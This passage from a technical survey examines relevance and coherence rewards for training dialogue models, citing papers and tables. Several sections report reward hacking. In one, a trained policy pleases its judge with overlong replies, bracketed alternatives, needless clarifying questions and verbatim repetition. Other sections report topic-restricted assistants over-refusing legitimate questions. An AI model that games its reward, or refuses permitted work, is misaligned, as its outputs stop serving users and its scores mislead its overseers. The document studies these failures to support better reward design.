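Suppose one message in seven is a question, and D is equally common after every question and never follows anything else. D is then seven times as common after the Lisbon question as it is among random replies, so its score is 7/8, or 0.875. A reply 10,000 times as common after the Lisbon question as among random replies would score 0.9999. A reply can therefore gain at most another 0.125 by being specific to this question rather than to questions in general. Mutual information, which takes the logarithm of the same ratio, keeps rising as replies become more specific.

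This ideal classifier would give a reply such as "ok" only 0.5 if it were equally common in every context, but cleaning the training data can remove even that limit on the reward. Sai and colleagues kept short generic replies out of their random negatives because such replies might suit any context, and they told annotators not to write them as good replies either. This makes the labels more accurate, but it leaves few generic replies of either kind in the final training data, so that data does little to determine the classifier's scores for them.

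A classifier that agreed perfectly with people wouldn't solve the problem. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced Google's Meena chatbot in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They also tested a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context.

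| Bot | Makes sense | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always generic | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

A reward based only on whether replies make sense would rank the generic bot above DialoGPT. Adiwardana and colleagues used DialoGPT without its backward model, which Microsoft hadn't released, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to DialoGPT, though this doesn't affect the generic bot's score of 70%.

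Labelling generic replies as mismatched would lower their score, but it would also teach the classifier something false, since people do give such replies. Scoring specificity separately, as Adiwardana and colleagues do, avoids this. Specificity is harder to judge, though. Their crowdworkers agreed on it 66% of the time, compared with 76% for whether a reply made sense. A designer also should not expect every reply to be specific. People's own statements made sense 97% of the time and averaged 86% across the two measures, which implies that only about 75% were specific.

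### Relevance against length

Microsoft researchers were among the first to put a classifier of this kind into a chatbot's reward, and the other term in the reward largely drowned it out. Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, built a chatbot with two networks. One chooses what kind of turn to produce, such as a question on the current subject or a statement on a new one, and the other writes it. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the choice, which kept the language from deteriorating. The reward was:

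$$r=0.67\,\mathbb{E}[\text{length}]+0.33\,\mathbb{E}[\text{relevance}]$$

To estimate both terms, they had the chatbot continue each conversation with a copy of itself ten times, for up to 20 turns. The relevance score came from a dual encoder trained with random negatives on 30 million conversations from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum.

Length can affect the reward more than twice as much as relevance, even though its weight is only double, because the published formula measures length in turns. One extra turn adds 0.67, while a relevance score between 0 and 1 can add at most 0.33. A change of subject that keeps the conversation going for one more turn therefore raises the reward, even if relevance falls to 0.

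After reinforcement learning, the policy changed the subject at least once in 94.4% of simulated conversations, up from 65.4%, and in 48.1% of chats with people, up from 38.1%. Chats with people grew only from 5.24 to 5.58 turns. Three judges also rated replies to fixed contexts on a 0–2 scale. The share they found irrelevant, senseless or ungrammatical rose from 27.9% to 34.1%, while the share they found informative and interesting rose from 24.4% to 27.3%. The average rating fell slightly, from about 0.96 to 0.93.

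Xu and colleagues encouraged changes of subject because people make them too. They had annotators label 500 conversations, and 78.2% contained at least one change of subject. Those conversations averaged 8.4 turns, compared with 7 for the rest. This is weak evidence that changing the subject prolongs a conversation, since a longer conversation has more chances to include a change.

A designer could also use a classifier trained on those labels as a topic reward, without listing any subjects. It reads a turn and the one before it and chooses among seven labels: three for staying on the subject, three for changing it, and one for turns such as greetings. After "I plan to have a tour in Tokyo this summer", a remark about places in Tokyo stays on the subject, while a plan to study English changes it. The reward could be the total probability of the three labels for staying. Xu and colleagues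 used the classifier only to label training data, and it was right 70.1% of the time. The annotators agreed only moderately, so some of its errors may come from turns where it was unclear whether the subject had changed.

### When the score rises faster than the ratings

In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) gave coherence a much larger role. They trained a bot to teach the contents of a passage through conversation, practising on a frozen student bot. One reward measured how much of the passage the teacher had covered, and the other was the output of a BERT coherence classifier. To keep the language fluent, they also continued to train the teacher on human conversations.

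The classifier's examples came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which people discuss encyclopaedia articles. The real next reply was the positive example, and all later replies in the same conversation were negative examples. Since the later replies usually share the subject, the classifier can't rely on vocabulary as easily as it can with random negatives. But some later replies would also have been good next turns, so some of the labels must be wrong.

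Each bot taught 16 passages from each of three sources. The 24 evaluators rated coherence and readability from 1 to 3 and overall quality from 0 to 3.

| Source and reward | Classifier score | Coherence | Readability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, none | 0.503 | 2.07 | 2.79 | 1.84 |
| Wikipedia, coherence | 0.807 | 2.42 | 2.81 | 2.34 |
| Wikipedia, both | 0.617 | 2.26 | 2.88 | 2.37 |
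| News, none | 0.521 | 2.28 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| News, coherence | 0.845 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 1.93 |
| News, both | 0.604 | 2.57 | 2.71 | 2.53 |
| Research papers, none | 0.565 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 1.40 |
| Research papers, coherence | 0.806 | 1.82 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| Research papers, both | 0.766 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 2.09 |

The coherence reward worked to a degree, since people found the bot more coherent on all three sources. But on news and research papers, people rated the bot trained on both rewards as more coherent than the one trained on coherence alone, while the classifier gave the coherence-only bot the higher score. The samples are small and the table has no error bars, so individual gaps may be noise. Still, the coherence-only bot had the highest classifier score on every source but the best human coherence rating only on Wikipedia, the source closest to the classifier's training data.

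The published replies suggest how this happened. When asked what Concorde was famous for, the bot trained only on coherence answered, "Concorde is famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04." The sentence has the right form for the question but garbles the fact. The bot trained only on coverage copied a correct sentence about the aircraft's years of service, which didn't answer the question. The bot trained on both rewards said that Concorde could fly at over twice the speed of sound.

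Cai and colleagues also tried an entailment classifier, which decides whether a reply follows from the conversation, contradicts it or does neither. They noticed that the neutral class included acceptable but loosely related replies such as "That's interesting!", so they gave each class a fixed score. This lets the designer set the reward for generic replies directly. But all neutral replies get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the good ones over the bad ones.

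They concluded that the Wizard of Wikipedia classifier was the better measure of coherence. But they compared the resulting bots using only automatic measures, including the two classifiers. The Wikipedia classifier gave the bot trained with it higher scores on all three sources, and the entailment classifier did the same for its bot on two. A separate retrieval model scored the bot trained with the Wikipedia classifier slightly higher on all three, which is better but still limited evidence.

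### Sorting replies into grades

Classifier scores can also serve as rough labels for training another reward model. Khandelwal (2021), in *WeaSuLπ*, trained three scorers alongside a chatbot:

- The relevance scorer checks whether two halves of a conversation belong together. For its bad examples, Khandelwal replaced one half with part of another conversation or shuffled it.
- The coherence scorer looks for a turn that doesn't belong. For its bad examples, he replaced one of the bot's turns at random or shuffled its word pairs.
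- The flow scorer expects the bot's successive turns to resemble each other more than they resemble a random turn. Li and colleagues' 2016 reward penalised that same resemblance to prevent repetition.

The chatbot then talked to a simulated user. Replies that all three scorers rated at least 0.8 went into the top grade, along with human replies from the dataset. Replies scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 on all three went into a middle grade, and the rest went into the lowest. The new reward model learned to score the upper two grades higher than the lowest, and its scores were the reward used to train the chatbot.

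Grading makes the classifier less sensitive to noise but discards small differences. If all three scorers gave the Lisbon replies the illustrative scores above, A and D would both get the top grade and B the middle one. The 0.06 difference between the useful answer and the generic one would be lost. The later reward model might still use other information to tell them apart, but the grades would not train it to do so.

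Judges preferred this chatbot to a small GPT-2 model trained without reinforcement learning. On DailyDialog, they chose its simulated conversations 76% of the time and the other model's 13%; the rest were ties. For single replies, the split was 41% to 28%. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the gain was much larger for whole conversations than for single replies, and nobody in the test talked to the bot.

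We can't tell from these figures how much the reward contributed, because the two chatbots also differed in design and training. Khandelwal's automatic results isolate its effect better, since they include the same chatbot without the training on simulated conversations. With that training, Distinct-2, the measure of varied word pairs, rose from 26.8 to 28.4, and BLEU rose from 14.7 to 15.2. These gains are small, and neither metric is a good measure of relevance.

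### Keeping an assistant to a set subject

The operator of a business's chatbot usually decides what counts as on topic. A flight-booking assistant may have instructions to discuss only bookings, so it has to recognise when a user changes the subject and decline to discuss the new one. An assistant can look very good at this by refusing too much, because a stock refusal is a generic reply.

In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA built training data for keeping dialogue models on topic. For each of 540 scenarios, such as booking a dental appointment, a language model wrote a set of instructions and two conversations that followed them. It then wrote five distractors for each conversation, which were user messages meant to lead the assistant off topic. The desired response to every distractor was "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario."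 The researchers trained models to imitate these conversations, without using a reward.

For a harder test, two experts wrote 100 distractors for conversations about banking, a subject absent from the training data. That data consisted of distractors written by GPT-4 or by Mixtral, an open model. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo and three of NVIDIA's models.

| Model | Distractors refused | On-topic messages refused | Refusals that were wrong |
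|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5% | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 43 billion parameters, GPT-4 data | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 43 billion parameters, Mixtral data | 94.9% | 3.3% | 19.7% |
| 8 billion parameters, Mixtral data | 81.0% | 0.5% | 3.6% |

The model that caught the most distractors also made the most mistakes. Its error rate was 3.3%, but only 11% of the messages were distractors, so nearly a fifth of its refusals were wrong. Bad training examples may be partly responsible, since Sreedhar and colleagues found that Mixtral often wrote on-topic messages when asked for distractors, and their filter may have missed some. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model was trained on Mixtral's data and didn't refuse as much. The test also identifies refusals by key phrases that the trained models had been trained to use, so it may undercount refusals that GPT-4 Turbo worded differently.

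The hardest distractors look like ordinary follow-up questions. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a book recommendation is plainly off topic. A question about the best beaches near Miami is also off topic under the operator's rule, but a coherence classifier would probably give an answer about beaches a high score because it follows naturally from the conversation. The classifier's input doesn't include the operator's instructions, which determine whether the assistant should refuse.

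NVIDIA used the same data to train a separate topic classifier, *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, which it released in January 2025. The classifier takes the instructions and the conversation as input and outputs "on-topic" or "off-topic". In NVIDIA's example, the instructions forbid talk of travel, so a question about Barcelona's most popular beach is off-topic.

This label can't be used directly as a reward because it describes the user's last message, so every reply sampled for that message would get the same reward. The designer has to combine the label with a check on whether the assistant refused, and reward refusing off-topic messages and answering on-topic ones. Even then, with 11% of messages off-topic and equal rewards for each correct decision, an assistant that never refused would be right 89% of the time. If the designer rewarded only correct refusals, an assistant that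 always refused would get the top score.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, guard against both extremes by taking the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of legitimate questions an assistant accepts and the share of off-topic ones it refuses. An assistant that always refuses or never refuses scores zero. The formula needs a whole set of messages, so it suits choosing between trained models better than rewarding single replies. They gave language models instructions for 21 specialised assistants and tested them on legitimate questions and on unrelated exam questions:

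| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 73.14% | 99.91% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 73.71% | 94.22% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 98.48% | 56.67% |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion parameters | 99.05% | 99.32% |

If 11% of 1,000 messages were off-topic, the Mistral model would refuse all 110 of them, along with about 239 legitimate ones. In Hindi it accepted fewer than half of the legitimate questions. The Qwen model did well at both refusing off-topic questions and accepting legitimate ones, so over-refusal is avoidable, at least when the off-topic questions are this easy to spot.

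Other methods of restricting a model can make the same mistake. *Refusal Steering* (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it refuse political questions, but pushing for 100% refusal made it refuse most general questions too. *EverydayGPT* (2026), a question-answering system, refuses a question when the nearest passage in its library is at a distance of more than 1.5. It refused "Define cross-entropy" at 1.52, but accepted a question about who invented backpropagation at 1.48 and retrieved an unrelated passage. Moving the threshold could fix only one of these errors, and could make the other kind more likely.

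An assistant should follow some changes of subject even when the operator has restricted its topics. If a user of a carpet-cleaning assistant mentions chest pain, a topic classifier could correctly label the message off-topic, and a reward based on that label would favour the stock refusal. Operators can cover such cases in their instructions. For example, Sreedhar and colleagues' data includes instructions for an assistant that books eye exams to urge users with worrying symptoms to seek medical advice.

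Newer classifiers make exceptions like this easier to add because they apply a policy that the developer writes. By January 2026, NVIDIA offered one that covered both safety and staying on topic. Its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) can apply a custom policy to the assistant's response as well as the user's message, which removes one obstacle to using the output as a reward. The topic data also seem to help classifiers apply custom policies in general. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) added the data, with written reasoning, to the training of two safety classifiers, and their average scores on tests of custom policies rose from 0.871 to 0.893 and from 0.861 to 0.872.

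## Asking a language model to judge relevance

A language model judge extends the idea of a written policy. Developers give a general-purpose model the conversation, the reply and a written criterion, and the model returns a score. They can change the criterion by editing a sentence, without collecting new examples. The other modern method trains a reward model on human labels to predict how people would rate a reply. Either method should rank the five Lisbon replies much as people would, unlike most of the earlier scores. When Stanford researchers trained a small dialogue model using a judge's scores as the reward, the scores rose throughout training, but people never preferred the model's replies to human-written ones.

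### What the prompt asks for

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) includes the prompts for several judges that the paper compares with its own evaluation method. Each judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5.

| Judge | What it reads | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Eval | Latest message and reply | Relevance, coherence, naturalness and groundedness, each separately |
| ECoh-style | Latest message and reply | Coherence with the message |
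| GPT-4o, single turn | Latest message and reply | Overall quality, with 1 for unhelpful, off-topic or incorrect replies |
| GPT-4o, with history | Whole conversation | Overall quality, with 1 for irrelevant, contradictory or false replies |

The LLM-Eval prompt defines relevance as "how well does the response address the user's prompt?" It defines coherence as whether the response is "internally consistent and logically structured", regardless of the user's message. In the ECoh-style prompt, coherence instead means that the reply follows logically from the message and addresses what the user asked, and the prompt instructs the judge to ignore factual correctness.

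A competent judge might give the Lisbon replies these illustrative scores:

| Reply | Relevance | Coherence within the reply | Coherence with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, useful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, parroting | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C, word list | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D, generic | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| E, off topic | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A designer who took "coherence" from the LLM-Eval prompt would give the remark about baking bread the highest score. If the user had said ten turns earlier that they had no driving licence, the judge could identify reply A as useless only with the prompt that includes the conversation history.

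The relevance column ranks the replies well, but whole-number scores can leave the best replies tied. Suppose the policy starts opening reply A with "How lovely that you're visiting your sister in Lisbon in May!" The judge would probably give both versions a 5, so training would not discourage such openings. If the judge occasionally gave the plainer version a 4, training would encourage the policy to add them.

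### How well judges agree with people

Shil and Samui compared each method's scores for single turns with human ratings. The numbers below are rank correlations, where 1 means the scores and ratings put the turns in the same order. MT-Bench has short conversations, and MultiChallenge has longer ones.

| Method | MT-Bench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| ECoh | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| LLM-Eval | 0.54 | 0.49 |
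| GPT-4o, single turn | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, with history | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| SKG-Eval | 0.74 | 0.74 |

These correlations are for each method's overall score, so they don't show how well any method judges relevance alone. They do suggest that a judge should read the whole conversation, especially when it is long.

SKG-Eval's lead is less convincing because the metric combines scores for local relevance, historical consistency and logical coherence, the same three qualities listed in the instructions to the human annotators. It would also make a poor reward. Its relevance score is the embedding similarity between the user's message and the closest sentence in the reply, combined with similarity to a reference answer if there is one. Without a reference, a reply that repeated the question in one sentence could score well for relevance whatever the other sentences said.

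Language model judges also tend to give high scores to nearly everything. When Shil and Samui had one rate conversations by six different models, the averages all fell between 0.951 and 0.994 out of 1. They report a correlation of 0.73 between the judge's ranking of the models and people's ranking. The measure is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. But in their published scores, the two rankings agree on only 10 of the 15 pairs, which gives 0.33. With only six models, neither figure would be precise. Scores this close together are a problem for training, because only the differences between replies to the same context count.

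In earlier research, GPT-4o judged factual accuracy well but struggled with redundancy and self-contradiction. A judge that overlooks redundancy is likely to score parroted replies too highly.

### A model that learned to please its judge

As with embedding similarity, a judge that agrees with people on ordinary replies may still make a bad reward. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog. They split the dataset's conversations at every turn to get 76,052 training examples.

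For each context, the policy sampled 16 replies, and a judge compared each one with the reply that the person in the dataset had given. The judge was therefore assessing more than relevance to the context. It scored each reply from 0 to 1 for similarity (whether it had the same meaning and intent as the human reply) and from 0 to 1 for completeness (whether it preserved all the relevant information). The reward was the sum of the two scores. Gandhi and colleagues trained one version that wrote out its reasoning before replying and one that didn't.

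By the end of training, the judge's scores had risen to about 1.8 with reasoning and 1.4 without, but two other measures had fallen. The first was the average log-probability that the model gave to real human replies it hadn't seen in training. The second was how often two annotators chose the model's reply over the real one. They read 100 conversations per model and didn't know which reply was which. A model whose replies were as natural and appropriate as people's would be chosen about 50% of the time.

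| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as they seem to be, training on the judge with reasoning made each token of a real reply about 770 times less likely on average. A model can write good replies in a style that people don't use, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the model got worse. The win rates are stronger evidence, because the model won more than a third of its comparisons before training on the judge and none afterward.

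Reasoning made things worse here because it helped the model find what the judge would reward. Gandhi and colleagues found several exploits:

- Replies became far too long.
- They reaffirmed details of the conversation for no reason.
- They asked needless clarifying questions.
- They offered several alternative replies, using brackets to fit them in.
- They repeated recent turns word for word, as DialoGPT had after training on a backward model.

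The completeness score probably explains why the replies were long and offered alternatives. It measures whether a reply contains everything in the human one, but doesn't penalise anything extra. If the human reply to the Lisbon question were "Only for day trips", the policy could score well with "Yes, definitely (or no, or only for day trips)." The model that listed emotion words to match a reference raised its score in much the same way. The reason verbatim repetition scored well is less clear, since the judge had the human reply to compare it with. Perhaps real replies usually share names and subjects with the turns before them, and a small judge rewarded the overlap.

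Filters stopped some of the simpler exploits, and a reward based on length led to new ones.

The judge, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was weak, and the evidence that it agreed with people was indirect. On 50 samples, ratings from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 for similarity and completeness. On 100 samples, Qwen's ratings correlated with Claude's at above 0.5. If both correlations were 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's ratings and people's could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so Qwen's ratings may have had little to do with people's. Gandhi and colleagues had also considered judging intent and style, but even Claude's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34 and 0.35 on those.

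All the exploits worked less well on Claude, which Gandhi and colleagues didn't train against because of its cost and rate limits. This is encouraging, but the policy had learned those exploits by trial and error against Qwen. A policy trained against Claude would learn to exploit Claude's weaknesses, and this experiment didn't measure how bad those are. A stronger KL penalty might also have helped. The one they used was very low, with its weight given as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another.

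### Training on the real replies instead

The most successful version had no judge. Its reward was the probability that the model gave to the real reply, y\*, after writing some reasoning, z. Gandhi and colleagues used this lower bound:

$$\log p(y^*\mid c)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(z\mid c)}\big[\log p(y^*\mid c,z)\big]$$

Training raises the right-hand side in two ways. It makes the real reply more likely after a given piece of reasoning, and it reinforces whichever of the 16 sampled pieces of reasoning makes the real reply most likely. The score applies only to the words the person wrote, so the model can't raise it by writing a long or flattering reply. Gandhi and colleagues removed the KL penalty because larger values made training collapse.

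With two annotators and 100 conversations, the gap between 49.75% and 47.25% is about five judgments out of 200, so people may not have preferred the version with reasoning. The log-probabilities are better evidence that reasoning helped. In one published example, a child is ill and the model with reasoning replies as the mother: "I'll call the doctor. Don't worry. I'll stay home with you today." The model without reasoning suggests that the child should go to the doctor. In another, someone's cat has run away. The model without reasoning asks where she went, and the one with reasoning says that it has a cat too and "She's very cute." Gandhi and colleagues count this as empathy, but someone whose cat is missing might not find the reply empathetic.

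This method suits a model meant to talk like the people in its data, but an assistant should often give better answers than those people would. Maximising the probability of human replies also led early chatbots to say "I don't know" so often, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure whether their model's replies were generic.

### Reward models with a separate relevance score

A reward model trained on human labels can give relevance its own score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) did this for long answers to factual questions, not for dialogue. Annotators marked three kinds of fault in the answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; claims that were false or unsupported by the source passages; and missing information. A separate reward model then learned to detect each kind.

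The relevance model splits an answer into sentences, then splits those at commas and semicolons. It scores each piece +1 if it finds no fault and −1 if it does, so the policy can be trained on which part of the answer to change. Reply A to the Lisbon question has three pieces, so it could score 3. The word list has six, so it would score between −6 and 6, depending on whether the model recognised a list as incoherent.

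Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed. The first two scores are the shares of text in which the reward models detected no faults, and a higher completeness score is better.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

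Relevance conflicted with completeness because the relevance model often marked background information as irrelevant, even though it makes an answer more complete. With more weight on relevance, the policy gave shorter, more direct answers and relied less on the source passages, which also made it less accurate. The conflict also appeared during training, when the relevance score rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered.

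Removing the relevance reward made the answers 76% longer, and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. The share of relevant pieces fell from 51.6% to 24.9%. The relevance reward prevented copying in this case because the policy was copying source material rather than the user's question, and much of that material didn't help answer the question.

The reward did more to preserve relevance than to improve it. The share of relevant pieces was 51.3% both before and after reinforcement learning, compared with 48.2% for a policy trained on people's overall preferences. Human evaluators saw a similar pattern. The relevance model judged only 69.6% of pieces correctly, and all 20 of the errors that Wu and colleagues inspected involved background information. The overall preference model was less accurate, predicting which of two answers people preferred only 57.2% of the time,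 perhaps because a specific question is easier to answer than which answer is better overall.

NVIDIA built a more general set of scores for assistants. *HelpSteer* (2023) contains 37,000 replies with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected new ratings of replies from stronger models, with at least three annotators for each. They trained a reward model to predict all five ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, and combined three of them into a reward:

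$$R=0.65\,r_{\text{helpful}}+0.80\,r_{\text{correct}}+0.45\,r_{\text{coherent}}$$

Coherence gets more than half the weight of correctness, but its influence is smaller than that suggests because its ratings vary less. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for correctness. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its ratings gives 0.29 for coherence and 1.02 for correctness. If the replies sampled in training vary similarly, coherence has less than a third of the influence of correctness.

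Human annotators also found it hard to agree on coherence. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, began at 0.169 for coherence and 0.465 for helpfulness. After clearer guidelines, further checks and the removal of about half the annotations, it was 0.428 for coherence and 0.791 for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues had to clarify, among other things, whether coherence should take earlier turns into account at all. The lack of variation in coherence ratings probably lowered kappa too, since it tends to be low when almost everything gets the same rating.

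Wang and colleagues concluded that producing coherent replies was "no longer a challenge" for the stronger models. That may well be true, but a coherent reply isn't necessarily relevant. For example, "Great question, it really depends on what you want" is coherent but doesn't address any specific topic.

### One overall score, or a written critique

NVIDIA's later reward models moved away from separate ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added human judgments of which of two replies was better, and combined the two kinds of training. The conventional reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) give each reply a single number, r, and learn from preferences with a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

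$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(c,y_1)-r(c,y_2))}}$$

Relevance still affects the reward r to the extent that it affects people's preferences, but the designer can no longer set its weight or monitor it during training.

Another drawback is that scores for different prompts aren't comparable. As Wang and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A group-average baseline removes this problem in training, but not in a context-swap test, where a reply might score lower in an unrelated conversation only because the model gives lower scores to every reply there.

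*HelpSteer3-Preference* also includes generative reward models, which write a critique of the reply and then score it. They resemble a language model judge but are trained for the task with reinforcement learning. The approach failed with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model and worked only with one that had already been trained to reason. A designer who wants a separate relevance score can ask a judge for one and add it to the overall score, as StepAudio 2.5 does with its rubric scores.

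### Rewarding consistency across turns

A judge can also check whether a reply fits the rest of the conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* trains models to play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner, and other developers could use these models as simulated users. Simulated patients tend to recover after a few kind words, and simulated students can be swayed just as easily. In an earlier project, for example, a teacher model could earn more reward by persuading its student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach.

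The researchers defined a score for whether a speaker contradicts itself:

$$C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t)$$

Here r_t is the speaker's turn t, and the judge J returns 1 if two turns are consistent and 0 if they conflict. A turn scores 0 if it conflicts with any earlier turn. But for two of the tested models, the score rose as conversations got longer, even though the speakers were drifting away from their personas. The researchers suggest that once a speaker has drifted, its new statements agree with each other.

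They therefore trained on a different score, which measures whether each turn fits the persona's written description. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged the turns, and the policy was a Llama model with 8 billion. They first trained the policy to imitate example conversations and then used reinforcement learning.

| Role | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
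| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the student and the patient, but nearly all of the chat partner's improvement came from the earlier imitation training. The gains lasted in longer conversations. After 60 turns, the patient still scored 0.877, compared with 0.571 for the original model.

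The paper doesn't report any exploits, but the reward could be exploited because the judge reads only the persona and a single line, not the conversation. A patient who said "I'm anxious and I can't see it getting better" in every turn could get full marks while ignoring the therapist. When GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations for each role, it gave the patient 60% for relevance, 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. These scores are consistent with a patient who had learned to repeat its symptoms, but without ratings for the original model, we can't tell whether training caused them.

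The judge agreed with people on 75% to 90% of lines, depending on the role, while people agreed with one another about 71–75% of the time. But in one published conversation about Napoleon, the judge gave the simulated student a perfect score even though its explanations described several lines as contradicting the student's background. Its prompt said to answer "no" when there was no contradiction, and it sometimes wrote "no" and then described one. A program that looks only for the "yes" or "no" would still reward those lines.

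A reward for consistency can also penalise justified changes, which the researchers acknowledge may happen with theirs when a patient feels better during therapy. For an assistant, the greater danger is that it learns to stand by its mistakes. SKG-Eval caps a turn's score at 0.4 when it detects a contradiction, unless the user asked for a change with a word such as "replace" or "instead". An assistant that corrected its own error without being asked would still have its score capped.

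## Combining and limiting the terms

Every relevance score overrates some kind of reply, so designers usually add several together, hoping that each will penalize bad replies that the others overrate. But in a plain sum, a very high score on one term can make up for a poor score on another. For the Lisbon question, averaging the similarity score and the coherence classifier's score still ranks the parroting reply first.

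To build the total reward, a designer puts the terms on one scale, chooses their weights, caps any term that the policy shouldn't maximise, and subtracts penalties for known faults. The designer sets the KL penalty last because its strength depends on the size of the rest of the reward.

### Putting the terms on one scale

Across the five Lisbon replies, the similarity and classifier scores have standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32, so a designer can add them without rescaling. The backward model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 1.86, so with equal weights they would influence the total about six times as much as the classifier scores.

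The usual remedy is to standardise each term across the replies sampled for the same context, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, before applying the weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why the order matters. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm with a group-average baseline, adds the rewards first and standardises the total. If it samples two replies, scores each on two pass-or-fail tests, and one reply fails both, the training signal is ±0.71 whether the other reply passes one test or both. Standardising each reward separately doubles the signal when the better reply passes both tests and leaves it at ±0.71 when it passes only one. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, this change raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

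*MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises its objectives so that differences in scale don't unbalance them. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a conversational system to suggest further edits to an image, standardises five rewards separately across eight samples.

Standardising a relevance term within each group turns trivial differences into full-sized training signals when all the replies are on topic. If four replies score 0.60 and a fifth scores 0.58, the fifth is two standard deviations below the mean, exactly as far as if it had scored 0. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation, measured once over many contexts, would avoid this, although the designer might have to measure it again as the policy changes.

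### Weights and caps

These are the combined scores for the Lisbon replies under three schemes. The last column keeps the cap and weights similarity at 0.1 and the classifier at 0.9.

| Reply | Equal weights | Equal weights, similarity capped at 0.60 | Capped, weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, useful | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.906 |
| B, parroting | 0.82 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| C, word list | 0.68 | 0.575 | 0.555 |
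| D, generic | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.816 |
| E, off topic | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.062 |

With equal weights, B scores higher because its lead of 0.31 on similarity exceeds its deficit of 0.23 on the classifier. Lowering the similarity weight below about 0.43 would put A first even without a cap. But changing a weight may affect training less than this calculation suggests, particularly when one reward is much easier to earn than the other.

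Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in no more than 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and one for length. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on hard competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. Copying a message is also easier than answering it, so small cuts to the weight of a similarity reward could well have little effect too, though Liu and colleagues did not test one.

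A cap replaces the similarity score s with min(s, 0.60). The similarity term still counts against D and E, but B no longer gains extra reward for being a near copy. The designer could choose the cap by using the same encoder to measure how high good human replies usually score. The crowdworkers in See and colleagues' study gave no sign of wanting more similarity than ordinary conversation contains.

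Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested limits on the overall score from a reward model. Without a limit, the score kept rising while the replies got worse. After one pass through the training data, a language model judge preferred them to the replies of the model before reinforcement learning only 0.1% of the time, after an adjustment for length. A fixed ceiling of 5 reduced the problem. The best version used a smooth limit:

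$$r_{\text{limited}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

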